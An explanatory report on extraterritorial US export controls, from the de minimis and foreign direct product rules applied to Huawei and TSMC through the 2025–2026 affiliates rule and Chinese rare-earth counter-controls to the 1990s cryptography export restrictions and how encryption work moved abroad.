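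The controlled share of the same machine can vary with its destination and price. Ordinary American bolts do not count for a sale to China, because anyone can send them there without a licence, but they do count for Cuba, where nearly everything needs one. If the machine also contains $100,000 worth of such parts, its controlled content is still 20 per cent for China but 30 per cent for Cuba. If the German company cuts its price to $780,000 to win a Chinese order, the controlled share rises to 25.6 per cent and the machine comes under American law, although none of its parts has changed. For a few sensitive items, any controlled American part is enough.

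American companies with factories abroad can also benefit from the rule. When the United States restricted sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, the American memory-chip maker Micron stopped shipping to it. Micron resumed some shipments within weeks, after concluding that those chips were not subject to the EAR. The 1982 order would have barred those sales simply because Micron is an American company.

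### Reaching goods with no American parts

Huawei also began removing American parts from its products so that the controls would no longer apply, a practice called design-out. By the end of 2019, engineers who took apart its Mate 30 phone had found versions with no American chips. But Huawei still depended on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured its most advanced chips, and TSMC used American machines and software.

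The foreign direct product rule covers some goods made abroad with American technology. When it was introduced in 1959, it covered a fairly narrow set of products. BIS wrote a much broader version aimed at Huawei in 2020 and another for advanced computing chips in 2022. Each version applies if the maker used certain American software or technology directly, or if essential equipment in its factory was a product of such technology. The versions differ in the goods and buyers they cover.

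| Version | Foreign-made goods covered | Buyer or destination |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Chips and other goods that Huawei or its listed affiliates designed | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| August 2020 | The same kinds of goods, whoever designed them | Deals in which Huawei or a listed affiliate takes part, or goods that will go into its products |
| October 2022 | Computing chips above set performance thresholds, and products containing them | China, whoever the buyer is |

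Without the August version, Huawei could have replaced its own chips with another company's standard ones. The 2022 version no longer required the buyer to be named.

For example, a Taiwanese factory might make a chip with no American parts for a Chinese company with no listed owners. The chip's controlled American content is zero, so it passes the de minimis test. But if the factory used an American etching machine that was essential to production, the chip meets the technology condition. If the chip also exceeds the performance thresholds and is going to China, it is subject to the EAR, and the factory needs an American licence to ship it. A less powerful chip made with the same machine would fall outside the 2022 rule.

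TSMC complied with the Huawei rule. It took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May 2020 and said it would ship nothing to the company after 14 September, when the grace period ended. The American claim was in some ways more ambitious than the one over Dresser France, since TSMC was not American-owned and in most cases did not use American designs. But TSMC needed American machines, spare parts and software to keep its factories running.

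### Listed companies and the companies they own

The restrictions on Huawei began with the Entity List, where BIS names foreign companies and other organisations that it regards as a risk to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed company with the items its entry covers, often including items they can sell to other companies in the same country without one. Huawei's entry, Bown explains, covered any product subject to the American controls.

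Until September 2025, listing a company did not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS listed Huawei and some affiliates in May 2019 and had to add dozens more that August. A listed group could in principle buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not yet found, or through a new one.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together owned at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a firm and another owned 20 per cent, exporters had to treat the firm as listed. If a listed company owned half of a second firm, and the second firm owned half of a third, the restrictions covered all three, although the listed company's economic share of the third was only a quarter.

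The rule also moved much of the work of investigating customers' ownership from BIS to exporters, who could no longer simply check a customer's name against a list. An exporter that knew its customer had a listed owner, but could not find out how large the stake was, needed a licence unless an exception applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the 50 per cent rule in November 2025, after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. The rule was therefore not in force in early December 2026. A subsidiary's listed owner was still a warning sign for exporters, but did not by itself mean that they needed a licence.

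Additions to the Entity List have also become part of the bargaining with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, June 2026) reported that a panel of American agencies had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with China.

In the 1982 pipeline order, the United States claimed authority over sellers because Americans owned them, whereas the affiliates rule restricts buyers because of who owns them. Buyers' ownership also matters under the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American nationality is still relevant, mainly through limits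 on what US persons may do for foreign weapons programmes and advanced chip factories.

### Blocking statutes and Chinese counter-rules

Britain issued its 1982 orders under the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, an early blocking statute. Such laws let a government forbid its companies to obey another country's rules. The European Union adopted its own in 1996 to counter American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It applies only to the foreign laws it lists, which do not include the EAR as a whole.

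Blocking statutes are weak when a company has more to lose in the United States than at home. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, and the EU updated its blocking statute to forbid companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project anyway. It had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing and that Americans held over 30 per cent of its shares. No European government could replace those banks. The sanctions were financial, but an export control can put a company in the same position.

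China has gone further and copied the American methods. It issued blocking rules in 2021, and in October 2025 it announced controls on certain foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The threshold for these products was Chinese material worth 0.1 per cent of their value, so $1 of it would have brought a $1,000 magnet under Chinese law. The usual American threshold would be $250. The controls also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the foreign direct product rule, and included a 50 per cent ownership test.

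China suspended these controls in November 2025 after Presidents Xi and Trump met. A year later it extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The extension covers six notices from 2025, including the two with the broadest reach over foreign goods and technology (Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026)). The American and Chinese suspensions end on the same day, which suggests that each government is keeping its rule available in case the other reinstates its own.

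Exporters still need Chinese licences for seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. In June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list, among them the defence contractor Oshkosh Defense and the mining company MP Materials. According to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), the order forbids people and organisations anywhere from supplying them with Chinese-made dual-use goods. A German distributor that resells a Chinese component to one of these companies now faces the kind of re-export rule that the United States has long imposed on Europeans.

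A multinational that needs American chipmaking equipment and Chinese magnets may have to comply with both countries' export controls on the same product, and each government may forbid a customer that the other allows.

### When do firms comply?

Dresser France and TSMC had both used American technology, but Dresser France claimed that it already had everything it needed to build the compressors. If so, cutting off its supplies would punish it without preventing the sale. TSMC could not have kept making advanced chips for long without regular help from its American suppliers. A state's claim to jurisdiction based on its technology is much stronger when the foreign company still depends on the supplier than when the supplier has already handed over the know-how.

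TSMC also had more to lose commercially by defying the United States than by dropping Huawei. In 2019 it earned about 60 per cent of its revenue from North American customers and an estimated 14 per cent from Huawei. Taiwan did not order it to keep supplying Huawei, whereas France had ordered Dresser to ship. TSMC's compliance therefore does not show that an extraterritorial rule would work against a company whose own government was determined to resist, or one that sold mostly to the target.

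The European Community warned in 1982 that if American jurisdiction came with American investment, other countries would resist the investment. It also expected European companies to question their technological links with American ones, since Washington could apparently cancel a contract at any time. The Community was a party to the dispute and gave no figures for either effect, but a supplier does have a reason to avoid American parts, even slightly better ones, if they might later make its product unsaleable. European satellite makers did this when they advertised satellites free of controlled American parts.

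How quickly a company can free itself from American export controls depends on which rule applies to it. The German machine maker in the earlier example could get below the 10 per cent threshold by replacing half of its controlled American parts. A chipmaker under the foreign direct product rule would have to replace American equipment throughout its factory, and perhaps its design software too, which could take many years. That difficulty strengthens Beijing's incentive to fund Chinese chipmaking equipment, which chipmakers in other countries could then buy too.

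Allied governments can reduce this pressure by adopting similar controls. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which already had their own controls. Dutch and Japanese companies could then deal with their own governments instead of BIS, and those governments had less reason to order companies to defy US controls, as Britain and France had done in 1982.

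## What did the cryptography controls of the 1990s restrict, and why?

Someone who has copied an encryption program needs nothing more from the company that wrote it, unlike a chip factory that depends on its American suppliers. Even so, the United States tried to control such programs throughout the 1990s. Until the end of 1996, it classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export it only with keys short enough for a determined outsider to find by trying every possible key.

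### Keys and key length

Encryption scrambles a message using an algorithm, which may be public, and a secret key. The key is a string of ones and zeros (bits) that the recipient needs to restore the message. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key until readable text appears, which cryptographers call a brute-force search.

Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion. The extra 16 bits make the search longer by a factor of:

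2^56 ÷ 2^40 = 2^16 = 65,536

The usual limit on key length for exported encryption was 40 bits until 1996. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the federal government adopted in 1977, used a 56-bit key. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* says IBM reportedly shortened it after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

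In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, showed how weak DES had become. It spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that tested more than 88 billion keys a second. The machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. The table shows how long a complete search would take at that speed.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
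|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

An average search takes half as long. The machine worked only on DES, and the usual 40-bit export software used other algorithms, so the 12.5 seconds indicates scale rather than a time anyone achieved. A richer attacker could build more machines. A hundred would search all the 64-bit keys in about 24 days, but even a million would need more than 100 trillion years to search all the 128-bit keys.

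### Encryption as a munition

ITAR covered software and equipment "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the State Department and the NSA also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had a socket where users could plug in their own.

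Before 1983 every export of an encryption product needed its own State Department licence. The government then gradually moved some products to the Commerce list. In 1990 it moved all products that only check a user's identity or show whether anyone has altered a message. A company could ask the State Department to rule that another product belonged on the Commerce list.

A ruling that moved a product to the Commerce list made it easier to export. After one government review, the company could usually sell the product abroad without asking again. Commerce officials had to decide within 120 days, consider whether similar products were available abroad, and give specific grounds for a refusal. The State Department, which handled products on the munitions list, had no deadline and could refuse a sale simply because it was against the national interest, and no court could review the decision.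 These rulings usually covered only object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Source code, which programmers can read and change, generally stayed on the munitions list.

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to make the ruling automatic for some mass-market software. To qualify, a program had to encrypt data with 40-bit keys and use RC2 or RC4, two algorithms developed by the company RSA Data Security. The agreement also limited key exchange, in which two computers agree on a key before sending data. Software often does this with public-key encryption, in which each side publishes one key and keeps a related one secret. These keys could be no longer than 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones to give the same protection, because an attacker has quicker methods than trying every possibility. The program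 also had to prevent users from changing the encryption or lengthening the keys.

To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a random key, then compared the company's encrypted result with the correct answer. It published the conditions in its own newsletter instead of the Federal Register and could change them without asking for public comment.

The National Research Council's committee found no analytical reason for choosing 40 bits and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise. Many people outside government assumed that the NSA would let a product leave the country only if it could easily break the encryption. The committee pointed out that, on that assumption, officials and companies could never agree on a strength for export, because approval would mean that the product was too weak.

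By the middle of the decade, people outside intelligence agencies could break a 40-bit key. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt an order form, with a made-up name and address, sent to the browser company Netscape in its "secure" mode. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the key in eight days, after searching just over half the possibilities. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all.

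Two and a half years later, EFF's machine was more than 100,000 times as fast as the student's computer and cost about three times as much. It could search all the 56-bit DES keys in less time than the student's computer needed to search all the 40-bit ones. Special-purpose chips account for much of the difference in speed, but the general problem with a fixed limit on key length is that each doubling of an attacker's speed offsets one bit of the key.

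### What officials hoped to gain

According to the National Research Council, the controls had two official purposes. They were meant to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world, and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept and read foreign communications would decline in the long run, so they were not trying to stop that spread permanently. Licensing helped with the second purpose because companies had to explain to the government in detail how any encryption product they wanted to export worked.

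CoCom had tried to keep technology from one group of countries, but the encryption controls applied to nearly the whole world, including close allies. Only Canada was generally exempt. This broad reach made sense for intelligence purposes, since terrorists, drug smugglers or foreign officials might use ordinary commercial software in any country. But companies also lost sales to many customers who were of no interest to the NSA.

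Licensing figures from 1998, when the rules were already looser, fit the aim of monitoring better than the aim of delay. *Encryption*, part of a 1999 report to Congress from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), counted 1,753 applications in fiscal year 1998. Officials approved 1,575, returned 165 without action and denied 13. But these figures understate how restrictive the controls were, because they leave out products that companies weakened before applying or never tried to export.

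The controls also had a domestic purpose. American law did not limit the encryption people could use inside the United States, but the FBI wanted to be able to read the messages of domestic criminals. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes export controls as the Clinton administration's "indirect route" to influencing the home market. Most software companies did not want to pay to develop, test and support two versions of a product, so if they could export only a weak version, they would often sell that version to Americans too. Netscape did make two versions of its browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else, but getting the stronger version took enough trouble that many Americans used the weaker one.

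The controls also affected software that was supposed to be exempt. Kerberos, a program for checking the identity of users on a network, could also encrypt data. Most of the sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code to stay within the law, including the code Kerberos needed to check identities. One company told the National Research Council's committee that it had taken all the cryptography out of a product, although the rules would have let it keep the identity checks. Many companies either had not heard of the exemptions or did not trust them.

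### Exceptions for banks and American-controlled firms

Banks could get encryption of any strength for moving money. The NSA and other security agencies accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection, and banks were the main customers for encryption when the agencies made this exception. The State Department also generally licensed American and foreign banks to use strong encryption for their internal communications and for messages to other banks.

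American companies could usually get licences to use strong encryption in their foreign offices and subsidiaries, and so could other foreign firms under American control. They often received approval for 56-bit DES, and sometimes for longer keys. American ownership thus helped foreign companies get restricted encryption, whereas in the pipeline dispute of 1982 it had brought them under American restrictions.

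This exception suited multinationals that owned all their offices, but many did business through joint ventures, local partners and suppliers. It was also an informal practice rather than a published rule, and sellers often could not find out in advance whether the government would regard a foreign customer as American-controlled. Intruders broke into one of a large multinational's customer-support offices in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have protected the files, but the multinational had struggled to get permission to install it there because a Chinese company owned the site.

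### From key recovery to the rules of 2000

The administration looked for a way to allow strong encryption without losing access to the messages. Its answer was key recovery, in which a third party holds a spare key and gives it to the authorities when they have the legal right to demand it. A spare key also helps a company whose employee has lost the original. This is a better reason to keep spare keys for stored files than for telephone calls or messages in transit, since someone who loses the key to a call can call again.

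The government's first attempt, in April 1993, was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones and similar equipment. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key. The government adopted the system for its own sensitive but unclassified calls and hoped industry would follow, but companies strongly objected to the government holding the keys. In 1995 the administration proposed easing export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys.

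In late 1996 the Clinton administration offered companies a broader bargain. President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) set new conditions for encryption that moved from the munitions list to the Commerce list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) put the transfer into effect on 30 December. After a one-time review, companies could export key-recovery products with keys of any length to all but seven countries. They could also export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years, but only if they promised to develop or market key-recovery products. A company had to submit a business plan with milestones, and the Bureau checked the company's progress every six months before renewing the permission.

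The transfer did not give encryption companies all the usual advantages of the Commerce list. Clinton's order removed the requirement to consider foreign availability, on the grounds that discussing it in public could reveal classified information. It also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on licensing. The de minimis rule did not apply to encryption, which gave foreign companies a strong reason to design products without American components.

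The administration gave up most of these restrictions over the next four years, as pressure grew from industry and Congress.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | The government agrees to approve products with keys of any length for financial transactions, without key recovery |
| September 1998 | The administration announces that companies may export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and stronger products to American companies' subsidiaries, insurers, medical users and online merchants |
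| September 1999 | The administration announces the end of key-length limits for most customers |
| January 2000 | New rules put the 1999 announcement into effect |
| October 2000 | Exports to the European Union and eight other countries become easier, including exports to their governments |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers after a technical review. If they heard nothing within 30 days of submitting a complete request, they could start exporting. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. Subsidiaries of American companies could receive encryption without a review, and the companies could share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United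 States. The rules kept the restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

The government had therefore largely stopped trying to delay the commercial spread of strong encryption, but it still monitored that spread by requiring companies to submit many products for review and report some of their sales afterwards.

### When publishing code was an export

The controls also applied to people who were not selling software. Under the December 1996 rule, putting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, even if nobody abroad downloaded it. To avoid needing a licence, the site's owner had to take precautions, such as checking that each computer requesting the program was in the United States and making each user acknowledge the export rules. The EAR normally exempt published software, but this exemption did not cover encryption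 software.

Anyone could, however, export the same source code in a printed book. The State Department let a man named Karn export a book containing encryption code but refused to let him export a disk with the same code. In 1998 EFF published the design of its DES machine only on paper because putting it online might have been a crime. The government explained that it controlled software for what it could do on a computer, not for the ideas it expressed. Although a disk is easier to use, a foreign reader could type in or scan the printed code. The government knew this and reserved the right to control code printed in a form that a machine could easily scan.

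Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules in court. As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in two computer programs and in a set of instructions in English. According to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit federal appeals court opinion, he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, and it replied that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995. That June the department said the paper was not restricted, but the programs and the instructions still were.

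Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. In December she ruled that the ITAR licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and lacked the necessary safeguards. The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department that same month, so Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. Patel struck those down in August 1997, but put her order on hold while the government appealed.

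On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with the district judge by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the majority thought this standard put almost no limit on officials' discretion. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority also rejected the idea that an export rule affects only foreigners, because Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake and the rules affected what he could put online for other Americans.

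The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool. Most people used encryption software to protect their messages, not to discuss mathematics, so the judge did not consider a general rule against exporting it to be a rule about speech. The objection is serious because the same text can explain a method to a reader and, once a computer has translated it into object code, carry out that method. The majority answered that something that communicates ideas does not lose constitutional protection because it is also useful.

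In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The January 2000 rules, issued before that hearing took place, let people post freely available source code online if they sent the Bureau the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. In February the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could publish his code. The appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that in July 2003 she ruled that he no longer had standing, the legal right to bring the case.

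So Bernstein won the right to publish in practice, but his case left no appeals-court ruling in force. In April 2000 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. But the court also said that national security might sometimes outweigh the right to publish, and it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export controls were constitutional.

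## How did cryptography work move abroad?

American companies that could not export strong encryption looked for foreigners to write it. Sun Microsystems backed a Russian company, Network Associates licensed a Swiss product built from published American code, and RSA Data Security opened a laboratory in Australia. Meanwhile, many foreign companies and volunteers were writing their own encryption without an American partner. Only some of this work had moved from the United States, so the growth of foreign encryption does not by itself show that the controls pushed research abroad.

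### The ban on technical assistance

American law controlled technical help as well as software, so firms could not simply send American programmers to an office in a country with looser rules. ITAR already treated help with designing a controlled product as a defence service. When the Commerce Department took over regulation of commercial encryption in December 1996, it added a separate ban to the EAR. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on technical assistance by U.S. persons with respect to encryption items* barred US persons from giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, without permission if they did so "with the intent to aid" them in developing or making controlled types of encryption abroad.

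The ban applied to Americans wherever they lived. A programmer who moved from California to Brisbane was still a US person, and could break the law by helping an Australian colleague. Under the same 1996 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration treated American encryption software as American even after someone abroad had redrawn it, consulted it or mixed it with other code. A company that wanted to sell freely from abroad therefore had to keep its American staff and code out of the product, and in practice it needed foreigners who already knew how to write encryption.

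In 1998 Vince Cate, an American living on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, renounced his citizenship because of US export controls on encryption, having first become a citizen of Mozambique for about $5,000 (Wayner, 1998, *Encryption Expert Says U.S. Laws Led to Renouncing of Citizenship*). He was setting up a company to write software for electronic payments, and although he wrote none of the encryption himself, he supervised people who did. A lawyer who specialised in export licences thought this step was unnecessary, because the government was lenient with financial software. But Cate would have needed months to negotiate a licence, and a new one for each project. C2Net, a Californian maker of web servers, kept within the law by hiring foreign nationals in Anguilla and in Newbury, England.

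### Sun's Russian supplier

In May 1997 Sun, a large Californian computer maker, announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Moscow company founded by scientists from the Soviet space programme and 10 per cent owned by Sun. *Sun's Selling Of Encryption To Skirt Policy* (Bank, 1997) reported that distributors in third countries would ship the software to foreign customers to keep it outside American jurisdiction. The software offered 128-bit keys and triple DES, which applies the DES cipher three times to each piece of data.

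Elvis+ had based the product on SKIP, a method of managing keys that Sun had published about two years earlier. Humphrey Polanen, the Sun manager in charge, told a trade newspaper that Sun had given no technical assistance, according to UBM Channel. The law firm Steptoe, in *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, thought the plan was not clearly illegal but warned that the government might treat the publication of SKIP as a defence service or an export of technical data. It doubted that this argument would survive a constitutional challenge. Sun's developers would also need great discipline to avoid giving the Russians help that plainly counted as assistance.

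The Commerce Department began a review, and the NSA asked both companies for the source code. The software missed its planned August 1997 release, though the review may not have been the only reason, since Sun was still testing the product. According to *Sun Holding Off On Plans to Market Encryption System* (Clark, 1998), the plan was still on hold in March 1998, after nine months of inquiry. Lawyers had advised Sun that it did not need permission, but the US government was one of its major customers, and a Sun vice president said the company felt obliged to be a "good citizen".

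The government had held up the sale for months without announcing that Sun had done anything wrong. It had much less influence over the Russian developers. Polanen left Sun to start an Internet security company in Europe with Alexander Galitsky, the founder of Elvis+, where they planned to employ much of the Elvis+ development team. The inquiry kept the software from Sun's foreign customers, but it may also have helped create a European competitor.

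### PGP in twelve volumes

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program used mainly for email, in the early 1990s. After copies spread abroad over the Internet, the US government investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. In 1997 his company, PGP Inc., printed the complete source code of version 5.0 as a set of books, which anyone could legally export. Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, recalls working out the plan with two lawyers while he was a manager at the company. They chose a typeface designed for computers to read.

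Activists bought the books, 12 volumes with 6,000 pages of code, and took them to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Scanners misread characters, and one wrong character can stop a program from working, so the organisers asked for volunteers outside the United States to proofread 100 pages each. The volunteers needed only a computer that could process the error-correcting code for each page, not a scanner (Green, 1997). About 80 people took part, and by mid-August they had a working copy of PGP 5.0, according to Antonomasia's *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997).

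Europeans could already get PGP 5.0 without the books, because someone had put the American version on a Dutch server, presumably illegally. But the source code scanned from the books had left the United States lawfully, so a company could build a product on it with much less legal risk.

Network Associates, a large American security company, bought PGP Inc. in December 1997 and announced overseas sales the following March. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption* that a Swiss company, cnlab Software, had developed the product from PGP's published source code. Network Associates' Dutch subsidiary licensed it from cnlab and sold it. Swiss programmers made the version sold abroad, but its design and underlying code came from the United States.

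Markoff (1998), in *Export Laws Challenged by Sale Of Encryption Software Abroad*, wrote that Network Associates' European business had developed the program in partnership with cnlab. But Tech Monitor reported that the American company insisted it had given cnlab no technical assistance and did not know how cnlab had obtained the code. Both accounts could be true if only foreign employees of the European business took part.

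William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, conceded that Network Associates had technically done nothing wrong if it had supplied only published code. He then suggested that selling the product from the Netherlands might be an illegal re-export if at least 25 per cent of it was American (Rodger, 1998, *PGP to be sold abroad*). That was the usual de minimis threshold, although the 1996 rule had removed it for encryption. Cindy Cohn, Daniel Bernstein's lawyer, replied that code which had left the country as protected speech could not become a controlled export once abroad. Reinsch also admitted that penalties against a foreign company would be hard to enforce.

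In December 1999 the government licensed Network Associates to export full-strength PGP directly from the United States to nearly every country, as the company announced in *PGP Encryption Software Granted Worldwide Export License As Part of Landmark Decision* (1999). The Swiss version had gone on sale 21 months earlier.

### RSA in Japan and China

RSA Data Security, which sold the encryption toolkits that many American software companies built into their products, announced ventures in Japan and China in February 1996. The Japanese venture, Nihon RSA, was mainly a way to sell American technology. It would license RSA's toolkits to Japanese developers, and its products remained under American export controls. The company's newsletter, *Ciphertext* (1996), noted that RSA had already exported toolkits without the usual 40-bit limit to NTT, Mitsubishi and other Japanese companies, under State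 Department licences.

Japan was also developing its own encryption products. By June 1996 the telephone company NTT was selling a pair of chips that used triple DES and 1,024-bit public keys, well above American export limits. Markoff (1996), in *Japanese Chips May Scramble U.S. Export Ban*, reported that an NTT subsidiary had developed and made the chips. The work came partly out of a $120 million programme in which the Japanese government supported products for electronic commerce. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said NTT had already sold the chips in 15 countries, and RSA was negotiating to resell them in the United States. Bidzos had long opposed the controls and had an interest in making the foreign competition look strong. NTT still needed American permission to get the RSA software it wanted for its chips.

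RSA planned to pay government scientists at China's Academy of Sciences to write new encryption software based on RSA's general mathematical method. Clark (1996), in *China, U.S. Firm Challenge U.S. On Encryption-Software Exports*, reported that the result might be stronger than anything RSA could export. Lawyers thought the arrangement was legal as long as RSA gave the scientists no other controlled technology. The scientists would also test RSA's existing products by trying to break them. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, doubted that customers in other countries would trust Chinese encryption. Press reports in 1999 described RSA's Australian toolkit as its first strong product for worldwide sale, so the Chinese venture does not seem to have produced one.

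### SSLeay and the Brisbane laboratory

In 1995 two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, put a free encryption library called SSLeay on the Internet. Programmers could build its ready-made routines into their own software. It contained everything needed for SSL, the protocol that protects credit-card numbers and other data sent over the web. RSA's method of public-key encryption was patented only in the United States, so Young could use it without a licence.

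SSLeay let volunteers restore some of the security that American companies had to remove from their software before exporting it. They used it to add strong encryption to Apache, a free web server, and to several early browsers. In 1998 Netscape published the source code of its browser with the encryption removed. A team led by Young and Hudson quickly put full-strength SSL back in and released the result as Cryptozilla. Another Australian, Farrell McKay, wrote Fortify, a program that upgraded Netscape's 40-bit export browser to full strength. These examples come from *RSA Down Under* (McLellan 1999), an enthusiastic account by a consultant to RSA's parent company.

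RSA hired Young and Hudson for a new subsidiary in Brisbane, which it announced in January 1999. The subsidiary's first product was a commercial toolkit based on SSLeay. *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999) relays a newspaper report that the US Commerce Department approved the plan after months of negotiation, on condition that RSA used no American technology or staff to make the toolkit. *Australia deal sets stage for RSA encryption parley* (American Banker, 1999) reports that, in return, RSA could sell the toolkit abroad with keys of any length and without American licences for individual sales.

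As McLellan heard the story, Young and Hudson spent months proving to examiners from the Commerce Department and the NSA that the code was Australian. Young had to rewrite from scratch any part of SSLeay for which he could not document a foreign source. RSA's RC4 algorithm was a particular problem because someone had published it anonymously on the Internet, and nobody could show that this version came from outside the United States. Young wrote a new version from conference papers in technical libraries, and RSA produced its original code to show that the two programs were quite different. Years earlier, RSA had bought Young's version of DES for its own American toolkit.

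Young wrote all the code for his version of RC4, but he followed an American design. The government's test was therefore who had written the program and what they had worked from, not where the idea came from.

RSA also needed the Australian government's permission. Baker compared the move to leaving Minneapolis for Chicago to escape the cold. Australia's written rules were stricter than those of many other countries, and Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA Crypto Campaign* (1999) complained that the government refused to exempt mass-market and free software. But the controls mainly covered software on physical media such as disks, and the government had not extended them to the Internet. An Australian defence official suggested in 1998 that Young and Hudson should be prosecuted, but the communications minister described encryption as an opportunity for Australian companies.

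The Australian Defence Department gave RSA an export licence thought to be the first of its kind in the country, according to *Brisbane centre to ace credit card giants* (Davidson, 1999). RSA's parent company expected to add 18 to 20 programmers and support staff within a year. In March, the Israeli company Check Point licensed the toolkit for its network security products, which was the Brisbane office's largest sale up to then, according to *CheckPoint Gets Full-strength SSL from RSA-Australia* (McLellan, 1999). Check Point's technical support also had to come from Australia.

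Meanwhile, other programmers continued developing the free code under the name OpenSSL. Americans could use it, but the ban on technical assistance kept them from helping to write it.

### Counting foreign products

The main evidence on how widely encryption was made abroad comes from a survey that Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, ran from April 1993 to December 1997. By the end, it had counted 656 foreign products from 29 countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the list to 805 products from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms that the survey classed as strong, all of which could use longer keys than ordinary DES.

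The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web, but they also posted requests for information on Internet mailing lists and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides. They identified 149 in three weeks. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates.

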